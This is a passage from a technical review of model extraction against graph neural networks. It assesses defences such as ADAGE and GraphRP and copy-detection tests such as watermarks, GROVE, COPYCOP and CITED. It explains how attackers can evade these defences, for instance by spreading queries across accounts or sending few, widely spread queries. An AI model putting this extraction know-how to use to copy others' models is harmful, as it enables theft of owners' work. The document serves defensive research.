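| ACM | 90.0% | 87.3% | 32.0% | 87.3–88.9% | 33.3% |
| DBLP | 76.3% | 75.9% | 22.5% | 74.2–75.7% | 25.0% |
| PubMed | 83.1% | 83.6% | 23.3% | 82.5–83.4% | 33.3% |
| Citeseer | 81.9% | 82.1% | 14.5% | 80.8–82.6% | 16.7% |
| Amazon Photo | 91.4% | 80.4% | 13.4% | 90.1–92.6% | 12.5% |
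| Coauthor Physics | 94.2% | 93.8% | 39.4% | 91.3–93.2% | 20.0% |

ADAGE makes the embeddings useless for training, and honest users in these tests lose at most about three points. But on four of the six graphs, the surrogate does worse than a constant guess, even though its classification head was trained on true labels. An attacker with those labels could do much better by ignoring the target. ADAGE can remove only what the embeddings add to a surrogate, so these figures exaggerate the damage.

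Some results for link prediction, the task of predicting whether two nodes are connected, have a related problem. When the Cora target returned probabilities, ADAGE reduced a GIN surrogate's accuracy from 76.1% to 32.9%. Because each answer is yes or no, the surrogate's user could reverse every answer and be right 67% of the time.

Xu and colleagues tested ADAGE only against the three versions of direct matching from Shen and colleagues. They did not test it against contrastive extraction, although two of them, Boenisch and Dziedzic, had co-written the 2024 paper that introduced that attack.

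ADAGE would probably work against a contrastive surrogate that needs hundreds of answers. In the earlier example of an embedding with a length of 10, noise with σ = 32 leaves a cosine similarity of about 0.03, so a surrogate could learn little from such an answer with any loss. The noise might harm contrastive training slightly less than direct matching. Very noisy embeddings are also very long, so they would dominate training with a loss based on squared distance, while a contrastive loss mostly ignores length.

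### Who counts as an honest user?

ADAGE has little effect on honest users only if their queries stay in one part of the graph. Xu and colleagues say that, with rare exceptions, users of recommendation and fraud-detection systems do this. They don't support this with data from a real service, and some ordinary uses require answers from the whole graph, such as a bank screening every account for fraud.

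When honest users on ACM asked about five communities instead of one, accuracy with a GAT target that returned embeddings fell from 87.9% to 85.8%. Five communities is still a narrow range, because ADAGE divides ACM's training graph of about 605 nodes into 300 communities, averaging two nodes each. An example of an honest task in the paper covered about 20% of the communities, and a task twice as broad would reach the 40% at which the noise becomes severe.

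Coverage also never goes down, because ADAGE adds communities to a customer's record but never removes them. A long-term customer with varied questions would therefore get worse answers over the years. An owner could reset the record periodically, but this would also help a patient attacker.

### Attackers who know about the defence

Xu and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to ADAGE. Some repeated their queries to average out the noise, which helped only with a very large number of queries. Others used knowledge of the communities to limit how much of them their queries covered. This improved the surrogates, but they remained far less accurate than without the defence.

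ADAGE's greatest weakness is that it records coverage separately for each user account, so an attacker who divides the queries among several accounts looks like several customers with narrower interests. To counter this, ADAGE adopts B4B's method of transforming the embeddings differently for each account, for example by shuffling the order of the numbers. Honest customers lose little accuracy because each always receives the same transformation, but embeddings from different accounts no longer share the same coordinates. This should hinder a contrastive surrogate too, since it uses a single projection head for all the target's answers.

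An attacker can try to undo the transformations, and in the published tests surrogates improved as the number of accounts grew. Xu and colleagues argue that this is unattractive because the computation takes between 162 and 1,107 times as long as training a model from scratch. The longest run took about six hours, so training from scratch took about 20 seconds. Six hours would be little time to spend copying a model that took weeks to train.

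Labels can't be protected this way, because a class name must mean the same thing to every customer. For services that return labels or probabilities, the suggested remedy is to make queries more expensive when they reveal more about the model. The provider of any service can also use identity checks or computational puzzles to make accounts harder to open. ADAGE's strength is therefore limited by how well the provider can link accounts that belong to the same person.

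### Model reprogramming

*Defending against Model Extraction for GNNs with Model Reprogramming* (Wen, Wang and Huang, August 2026) presents GraphRP, a defence that judges each query on its own and so does not rely on accounts. GraphRP makes a model give wrong answers about unfamiliar graphs. It does this through model reprogramming, which changes what a trained model does without changing its weights, usually by adding something to its inputs or internal values.

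It works on models that classify whole graphs, such as molecules. GraphRP first reduces a query graph to a short list of structural measurements, including how many edges its nodes have, how tightly they cluster and the eigenvalues of its Laplacian. It then finds the squared distance $d$ between this list and the nearest of five typical lists from the owner's private data. A gate, $\alpha$, converts the distance into a number between 0 and 1, which controls how much GraphRP changes the embeddings $H$ in each layer:

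$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(d - m)}}, \qquad \tilde H = H + \alpha\,\lambda \tanh(\delta) .$$

The threshold $m$ is the distance at which the gate is half open. If $m$ is 0.5, distances of 0.1 and 0.9 give gates of about 0.02 and 0.98. The vector $\delta$ is the disturbance, and $\lambda$ limits its size. The owner trains $\delta$ and $m$ and keeps the model's original weights fixed. One part of the loss rewards correct answers on the private data. On unfamiliar graphs, another part rewards answers that differ from the original model's by at least a set margin.

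Wen and colleagues tested GraphRP against three surrogate designs, all trained on class probabilities. The MUTAG dataset contains molecules that may cause mutations, ENZYMES contains proteins, and NCI1 contains molecules screened for activity against cancer cells. The ranges show the accuracy of the three surrogates.

| Data | Surrogates, no defence | Surrogates with GraphRP | Honest user, no defence | Honest user with GraphRP |
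|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 76.5–93.4% | 60.3–78.2% | 94.5% | 93.2% |
| ENZYMES | 56.1–68.5% | 36.4–57.5% | 66.3% | 64.7% |
| NCI1 | 63.5–82.0% | 52.1–68.2% | 84.5% | 81.6% |

GraphRP reduced the surrogates' accuracy by 6 to 20 points, more than any of the five other defences tested. Some surrogates were still useful, including one with 78.2% accuracy on MUTAG. Accuracy for honest users fell by 1.3 to 3.0 points. Wen and colleagues put this loss below 2%, but their own figures for NCI1 contradict that. GraphRP also made the target model about 8% slower.

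They did not compare it with ADAGE, because only one of the two defences needs a record of each customer's queries. The tests against attackers who imitate the structure of honest graphs are hard to interpret. One table shows surrogate accuracy rising from 60.3% to 61.5% when the attacker adapts, but another shows it falling to between 50% and 57%, which would mean that adapting weakened the attack.

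A theorem in the paper gives a lower bound on how much worse the surrogate performs than the target on honest queries. The bound is a positive term that grows with the gate and the disturbance, minus a penalty that grows with the difference between honest and attacking graphs. If the two groups never contain the same graph, as the paper assumes, the penalty is $2M$, where $M$ is the largest possible loss. The positive term approximates part of that loss, so it can't exceed $M$. The bound is therefore negative and guarantees nothing, which leaves the experiments as the only evidence for GraphRP.

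GraphRP is designed for attackers who lack data like the owner's, whereas contrastive extraction on graphs assumes that the attacker has such data. The attacker's queries would resemble the owner's data, so the gate would stay almost closed and the attacker would get nearly correct answers. Wen and colleagues tested an attacker with some of the private data, which made up 10% of the queries, and surrogate accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 63.6%, but an attacker whose queries all resemble the private data is much harder to defend against.

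GraphRP doesn't yet protect models that answer queries about single nodes, and its tests didn't include targets that return embeddings. The method might need changes for both. In each layer, it adds the same vector to every node in a graph. In the last layer, this only shifts all of the graph's embeddings equally, and a classification head trained on them could correct for the shift. Disturbances in earlier layers would have more complicated effects, so only an experiment could show how well a contrastive surrogate would perform.

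### How many answers does an attacker need?

ADAGE assumes that a good copy requires answers from many parts of the graph. Xu and colleagues support this with an experiment on ACM, in which queries spread across communities produced better surrogates than queries from similar nodes. But an attacker can spread a small number of queries widely. The label-only attack by Podhajski and colleagues needed only 100 queries on Coauthor Physics.

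No one has run that attack against ADAGE in these studies, but the result can be predicted from its published formula. ADAGE divides the Physics training graph into 300 communities, so 100 queries can cover at most a third of them. Even if every query reaches a new community, the chance of a swapped class is about 3% by the hundredth query. Over all 100 queries, ADAGE would change about half a label on average. An attacker who asked for embeddings instead would receive them with added noise of σ at most 0.0002, so ADAGE wouldn't protect against a contrastive surrogate trained on 100 responses either.

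The number of labels ADAGE changes depends heavily on how many communities the owner divides the graph into. On Amazon Photo it uses 150, so 100 queries could cover two thirds of them, and ADAGE might then change as many as 25 of the 100 labels. Xu's team chose the number of communities to separate attackers from honest users in their own tests, where the attackers made more queries.

Changing labels at random from the first query would avoid the delay. Podhajski and colleagues tested all their attacks, including contrastive extraction, against a target that changed 10% of its predictions, and their label-only attack still did best. This kind of defence also harms every customer equally. Changing 10% of labels would reduce a target's accuracy from 96% to about 86%, and an attacker with enough answers could still learn the correct pattern from the unchanged 90%.

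An owner could instead make ADAGE stricter, but a threshold low enough to spoil the attacker's answers would leave little margin for honest customers with slightly broader needs. On ACM, 100 queries would cover at most 33% of the communities, while the example honest task covered about 20%.

If a model is valuable because its encoder is hard to replace, attackers may need thousands of embeddings from all over the graph to copy it, which would give ADAGE far more queries to analyse. Researchers have tested these defences mainly on easy graphs, where the owner has the least to protect.

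## Testing whether a model was copied

An owner who can't stop people from copying a model may still want to prove that someone did. Typically, a rival releases a similar model, and the owner or a neutral expert can send it graphs and record its answers. They must then determine whether the rival trained the model on the target's answers or independently on similar data.

Agreement between a target model and a suspected copy doesn't prove copying, because independently trained GNNs of the same design often agree on more than 95% of nodes. The owner needs to find a property that surrogates inherit from the target and independent models lack. A rival might also have trained on the owner's dataset without querying the target. *GROVE* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2024) counts such a model as independent, because taking someone's data is a different wrong from copying their model.

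The evidence that a model was copied can be a watermark or a fingerprint. A watermark is something the owner builds into the model during training, such as a strange answer to a strange input, and adding one can make the model less accurate. A fingerprint is a trait the model already has, so using one leaves the model unchanged, but the owner has to find a trait distinctive enough to identify the model.

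### Why a copy need not inherit a watermark

In one common watermark, the owner sets a few features of some nodes to unusual values, called a trigger, and trains the model to put all those nodes in the same class. If a suspect model also puts them in that class, the owner has evidence of copying, because a model trained independently would be unlikely to do so.

But a surrogate learns only from the target's answers to the attacker's queries. If the attacker sends only ordinary nodes, which don't carry the trigger, the target's strange answers to nodes with the trigger never enter the surrogate's training data. The surrogate's response to the trigger then depends on how it generalises from ordinary nodes.

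In one part of their benchmark, Zhao and colleagues ran twelve attacks on watermarked targets and looked for each watermark in the surrogates. These are the results for Amazon Computers:

| Watermark | Detected in target | Detected in surrogate | Surrogate's median fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorWM | 100% | 59.2% | 71.1% |
| RandomWM | 100% | 14.7% | 85.3% |
| SurviveWM | 100% | 10.0% | 74.6% |
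| ImperceptibleWM | 100% | 0% | 84.3% |

The figure for SurviveWM is no better than chance, because Amazon Computers has ten classes and a random guess would be right 10% of the time. Its rates on other graphs are also about what random guessing would give, at roughly 34% on PubMed (three classes), 20% on Coauthor Physics (five classes) and 12% on Amazon Photo (eight classes). The 34% survival rate on PubMed is therefore not evidence of copying.

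BackdoorWM survived better on Amazon Computers, at rates from 5% to 70% depending on the attack. On RomanEmpire, its rate never exceeded 5.9% in a test that varied the number of queries and the type of answer. ImperceptibleWM disappeared on Amazon Computers but survived several attacks on PubMed in every run. An owner therefore can't assume that a watermark that survived on one graph will survive on theirs.

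A surrogate can copy a model's ordinary behaviour well without retaining its watermark. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the extraction method from BackdoorWM's original study on CiteSeer, the surrogate's median fidelity was 83%, but the watermark's detection rate was 0%.

Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the explanation about queries. On MSRC-9, a collection of small graphs, attacks that used real graphs preserved SurviveWM on 0% to 15% of the trigger inputs, while three attacks that generated artificial graphs preserved it on 41% to 47%. They suggest that the artificial graphs reached the same unusual region of inputs as the triggers. Contrastive extraction queries real nodes, so it is more like the attacks that used real graphs and mostly lost the watermark.

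### PreGIP and pretrained encoders

A watermark that depends on class labels doesn't suit an owner who sells a pretrained encoder, because customers choose their own classes later. Dai, Lin and Wang (2024), in *PreGIP*, put the mark in the embeddings instead. They create pairs of artificial graphs with random features and different sizes and densities, then train the encoder to give both graphs in a pair nearly the same embedding. If $h_w^a$ and $h_w^b$ are the embeddings of pair $w$, and $h_i$ is the embedding of a real graph, the extra loss is

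$$\mathcal{L}_W = \sum_w \Big( \lVert h_w^a - h_w^b \rVert^2 + \sum_{k \in \{a,b\}} \sum_i \max\big(0,\ m - \lVert h_w^k - h_i \rVert^2\big) \Big).$$

The first term pulls each pair together. The second penalises artificial graphs whose squared distance from a real graph is less than $m$. This prevents the encoder from giving every graph the same embedding and limits the mark's effect on the graphs customers care about.

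A classifier built on the encoder should then put both graphs of a pair in the same class, and the owner measures how often a suspect model does this. Dai and colleagues prove that the classes must match if the two embeddings are close enough, where the distance allowed depends on how far the classifier's top class score exceeds the others. Because a thief would probably fine-tune the encoder, they also train it so that the mark survives small changes to the weights.

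A high score alone doesn't prove theft, so the owner needs scores from independent models for comparison. An independent classifier with two classes might put almost all the artificial graphs in one class because they resemble nothing in its training data. It would then match on almost every pair.

PreGIP is meant for when the thief has the encoder itself. Someone who extracts a model through queries has no reason to send its artificial graphs, so the surrogate is unlikely to learn the watermark.

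### GROVE compares embeddings

A GNN's embeddings can serve as a fingerprint. Two independently trained GNNs usually give the same node different embeddings, even if they share an architecture and a training set. If a surrogate learned to match the target's embeddings, its own should be much closer to them.

Waheed and colleagues found that a simple limit on distance caused too many errors, because the distances for surrogates and independent models overlapped. GROVE therefore trains a classifier for each target. A neutral verifier trains some surrogates and some independent models, runs them all on the same graph, and computes a list of squared differences for each node:

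$$d_v = \big((h_{v,1}^T - h_{v,1}^S)^2,\ \ldots,\ (h_{v,k}^T - h_{v,k}^S)^2\big).$$

Here $h_v^T$ is the target's embedding of node $v$, $h_v^S$ is the other model's, and $k$ is the number of values in each. The classifier learns which lists come from surrogates. GROVE flags a suspect model if the classifier assigns more than half of the model's nodes to the surrogate group. This share was typically about 90% for real surrogates and 10% for independent models.

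In tests on six graphs, GROVE detected every surrogate trained with Shen and colleagues' direct matching. It wrongly flagged 3.4% of independent models on Amazon Photo, 2.2% on ACM and at most 0.2% on the other four graphs. These independent models had trained on the same data as the target, which makes them especially hard to distinguish from copies. In later tests by Zhao and colleagues, GROVE had a false-positive rate of 0.4% but detected only 74% of the surrogates.

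The comparison works only if both embeddings have the same length and their coordinates correspond. A rival could break this correspondence by shuffling the coordinates, without making the embeddings less useful to customers. ADAGE creates the same difficulty because it transforms the embeddings differently for each account, so an owner who uses it would have to try each account's transformation in turn.

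Waheed and colleagues use a procedure to stop people from disguising copied models. Every owner registers a timestamped cryptographic record of a model before releasing it. In a dispute, both sides give their models to a verifier, who checks for added layers that could transform the output. The procedure works only if rivals register their models and hand them over.

### COPYCOP looks for unresponsive points

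Nandakumar and Chakrabarti presented COPYCOP in May 2026 as a test that can detect disguised copies through queries alone. It examines how embeddings change when a node's features change slightly.

A stationary point consists of a graph with features $X$, a node $i$, and a direction $w$ in which a tiny change to that node's features has no first-order effect on its embedding:

$$\nabla_w h_i(X) = 0 .$$

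Suppose a rival copies the embedding exactly and then disguises it with a transformation $\phi$, so that the copy returns $h_i' = \phi(h_i)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_w h_i' = J_\phi\,\nabla_w h_i ,$$

where $J_\phi$ is the matrix of $\phi$'s derivatives. If $\nabla_w h_i$ is zero, so is the product, which means that every stationary point of the target is also one for the copy. The proof also assumes that $\phi$ is locally invertible, in the sense that a small change to its input in any direction changes its output to first order. The copy then has no additional stationary points either.

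If a model has one feature $x$ and the embedding $(x-3)^2$, the embedding's slope is zero only at $x=3$. A rival could disguise the embedding as $5(x-3)^2+2$ or $e^{(x-3)^2}$, but both still have zero slope only at $x=3$. An independent model with the embedding $(x-4)^2$ has a slope of −2 at $x=3$.

Real surrogates are imperfect, so COPYCOP checks whether their embeddings move unusually little. It changes the features by a small amount $\delta$ and computes

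$$q = \frac{\lVert h_i(X+\delta w) - h_i(X) \rVert}{\lVert h_i(X) \rVert}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\text{average } q \text{ at the target's stationary points}}{\text{average } q \text{ at random points}} .$$

In the first formula, $X+\delta w$ means that only node $i$'s features change. If a suspect model's embeddings move by an average of 0.2% at the target's stationary points and 4% at random points, $\beta$ is 0.05, which suggests copying. For an independent model, the two averages should be similar, so $\beta$ should be close to 1. The experiments use a more stable version that ranks each movement at a stationary point against those at random points and averages the percentiles. Independent models should then score around 50.

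To find a stationary point, the owner starts with a realistic graph and adjusts its features until the target's embedding barely responds to further small changes, with a penalty for moving far from the starting features. Between 20 and 40 points are enough for nearly the best detection rate. The owner can generate new points for each test, so a leak of old ones does little harm.

The method assumes that independent models have different stationary points from the target. Nandakumar and Chakrabarti offer some evidence for this, since independent models scored around 50 on most of their datasets. If a copy is exact, even a small difference is enough to distinguish it from an independent model. For example, if 10% of the target's stationary points are not stationary for an independent model, the chance that 40 randomly chosen ones are all stationary for that model is $0.9^{40}$, or about 1.5%.

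The guarantee also requires the surrogate's error to be much smaller than the change $\delta$. This is demanding because two functions can have similar values but very different slopes. For example, adding $0.01\sin(100x)$ to $(x-3)^2$ never changes the value by more than 0.01, but it can change the slope by as much as 1. A high-fidelity surrogate therefore may not share the target's stationary points.

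Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tested COPYCOP on 14 datasets, using surrogates trained to output embeddings similar to the target's. They compared it with a version of PreGIP adapted to score embeddings. The table shows each method's average AUC for distinguishing surrogates from independent models.

| Target's design | COPYCOP | PreGIP |
|---|---|---|
| GCN | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| MixHop | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| GIN | 0.96 | 0.65 |
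| GraphSAGE | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| ARMA | 0.89 | 0.76 |

COPYCOP separated the two groups perfectly in 51 of the 70 combinations of dataset and design. But its AUC was only 0.64 (0.5 is random guessing) for GraphSAGE on DBLP and for GIN on the Amazon dataset. PreGIP's lower scores don't show that it fails at its intended purpose of identifying stolen encoders.

The embeddings in these tests were also short, with only eight numbers each for 11 of the 14 datasets, compared with 64 to 256 in the extraction experiments of Shen and colleagues. Finding a stationary point takes more time when embeddings are longer.

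Rotating the embeddings, rescaling them all by the same factor or adding dimensions never changed COPYCOP's results, but exponentiating every number in the embeddings changed the result in up to 40% of comparisons with independent models. Averaged over 20 transformations, 1% to 10% of COPYCOP's results changed, compared with 15% to 26% of GROVE's, depending on the target's design.

That comparison exaggerates COPYCOP's advantage because it counts three transformations that change the embedding's length as complete failures for GROVE. Without them, GROVE's results changed less often than COPYCOP's for GCN targets (about 1% versus 5%) and MixHop targets (2% versus 8%), but more often for GIN and GraphSAGE targets. COPYCOP's clearest benefit is that it works when the two models' embeddings have different lengths.

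### CITED works with labels too

If a suspect model returns only labels, queries can't be used to compare its embeddings with the target's. The method in *CITED*, from February 2026, can use either labels or embeddings. It selects nodes near the target's decision boundary, where a slight change could alter the predicted class. Surrogates should resemble the target there more than independent models do.

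To find these nodes, the method picks those with the lowest values of

$$s(v) = \text{ReLU}(z_2 - z_1) - \lambda H(p),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the highest and second-highest class scores, $\lambda$ is a weight, and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the class probabilities, a measure of uncertainty. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Since $z_2$ can't exceed $z_1$, the first term as published is always zero and only entropy matters.

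A node with higher entropy is not always closer to the boundary between classes. A node with predicted probabilities of 0.50, 0.50 and 0 is exactly between two classes and has an entropy of 0.69. One with probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 has a higher entropy, 1.04, even though one class is clearly the most likely. The method then adds more nodes to the test set, based on how closely they resemble the boundary nodes and whether their neighbours have different predicted classes.

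For labels, the test measures how often the suspect and the target agree on the selected nodes. For embeddings, it uses the 2-Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of points would have to move to match the other.

*CITED* reports results as ARUC, a score that is higher when a test both detects surrogates and clears independent models over a range of thresholds. Using embeddings, its method scored 66.5 on CiteSeer and 61.7 on Coauthor Physics, while GROVE scored 63.1 and 48.0. Using labels on CiteSeer, it scored 59.3, while three watermarking methods scored between 15.3 and 20.5. It is much faster than GROVE, which generally takes up to three hours to prepare for each target.

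The paper's theoretical guarantee is less useful because it assumes that a surrogate is the target with slightly altered weights. An attacker normally trains a surrogate from new random weights and may use a different architecture.

*CREDIT* (2026) presents another ownership test, which comes with a formal certificate. Zhao and colleagues applied it to surrogates that classify whole graphs, where its AUC was 0.78 on ENZYMES and 0.75 on PROTEINS.

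### The risk of false accusations

Even a low false-positive rate can produce many false accusations if an owner tests many models. Waheed and colleagues also trained a stronger version of GROVE, which wrongly flagged 1.4% of independent models on Amazon Photo. If an owner used it to test 1,000 models and one was a copy, it would flag about 14 independent models as well as the copy, so only about one accusation in 15 would be correct. A positive result is much stronger evidence when the owner already has a reason to suspect a rival, such as records of the rival's queries.

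An owner can't tell from AUC how many independent models a particular threshold would flag. COPYCOP suggests training several independent models on the target's data and setting the threshold from their scores. The results of any of these tests depend on the choice of comparison models. *CITED* defines an independent model as one that a third party trained on unrelated data, which leaves out the hardest case, a model that an honest rival trained on the same data as the owner's.

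A dishonest owner could also try to fake a match. Registration dates prevent an owner from claiming that an older model is a copy of a newer one. GROVE also guards against faked matches by having the verifier choose the test graph. With COPYCOP, an owner who chose the test points could keep only those where the rival's embeddings moved very little. A verifier could prevent this by running the search and choosing the points.

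### Contrastive surrogates

None of these studies reports a test on a surrogate trained with a contrastive loss. GROVE and CITED were tested on surrogates from Shen and colleagues' method, and none of the twelve attacks in the benchmark is contrastive. How well the tests would work on contrastive surrogates can therefore only be inferred.

Testing for copying is difficult mainly because the contrastive loss doesn't force the surrogate to match the length of the target's embeddings or any information that the projection head discards.

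The verifier could still run GROVE, because the published attack uses one head for both models, so their embeddings have the same number of coordinates. But differences in vector length and the discarded information would increase the squared distances. A classifier trained on direct-matching surrogates might then mistake a contrastive surrogate for an independent model. Waheed and colleagues warn that GROVE may miss copies with low fidelity, and contrastive surrogates often have lower fidelity than direct ones.

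A verifier could try to solve this by adding contrastive surrogates to the classifier's training data. The same approach worked against pruning, in which a rival sets some of a surrogate's weights to zero. The original GROVE missed many surrogates with 30% to 40% of their weights pruned, but it detected nearly all of them after training on pruned examples.

The difference in length may be manageable for COPYCOP. Rescaling every embedding to length one changed its results in at most 6% of comparisons. But in that test, each new embedding depended only on the old one. A contrastive surrogate's lengths can vary independently of the target's embeddings, so its embedding might grow or shrink at a point where the target's doesn't change. The verifier could reduce this problem by rescaling the suspect's embeddings before measuring how they move. The verifier can't correct for the discarded information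 as simply, because it doesn't know the rival's projection head.

The altered graphs could be a bigger problem for COPYCOP. Training on them makes the surrogate give similar embeddings when features are missing, so it may respond weakly to feature changes everywhere. The difference between stationary and random points would then be smaller and harder to detect.

CITED's label test doesn't depend on embedding lengths or coordinates, but it requires the surrogate to match the target's predictions near the decision boundary. A surrogate whose classification head was trained on true labels may not match them. CITED's embedding test is sensitive to embedding length, although rescaling both models' embeddings might help.

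### Copies with an untrained encoder

An attacker who uses an untrained encoder and fits only the head to the target's labels leaves even less to detect. GROVE and COPYCOP should correctly classify the encoder as independent, because it learned nothing from the target. But the whole model is still a copy in the sense used here, since its head was trained on the target's labels.

Any evidence of copying would have to come from the labels. In the 100-label attack on Coauthor Physics, about four of the target's labels would be wrong. The other 96 would match the true labels, which an honest rival might use. An owner who kept records of the queries could check whether the suspect model repeats the mistakes.

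A match would prove little, because independent models often make the same mistakes. Klabunde and Lemmerich found that on PubMed, an independent model repeated a given mistake about 93% of the time. At that rate, it would repeat all four mistakes about 75% of the time if the mistakes were unrelated.

The owner could get stronger evidence by giving a few random wrong answers, which an independent model would be unlikely to repeat. But honest customers would also receive those answers, and a small head trained on fixed embeddings might not learn them, especially if nearby nodes had the correct labels.
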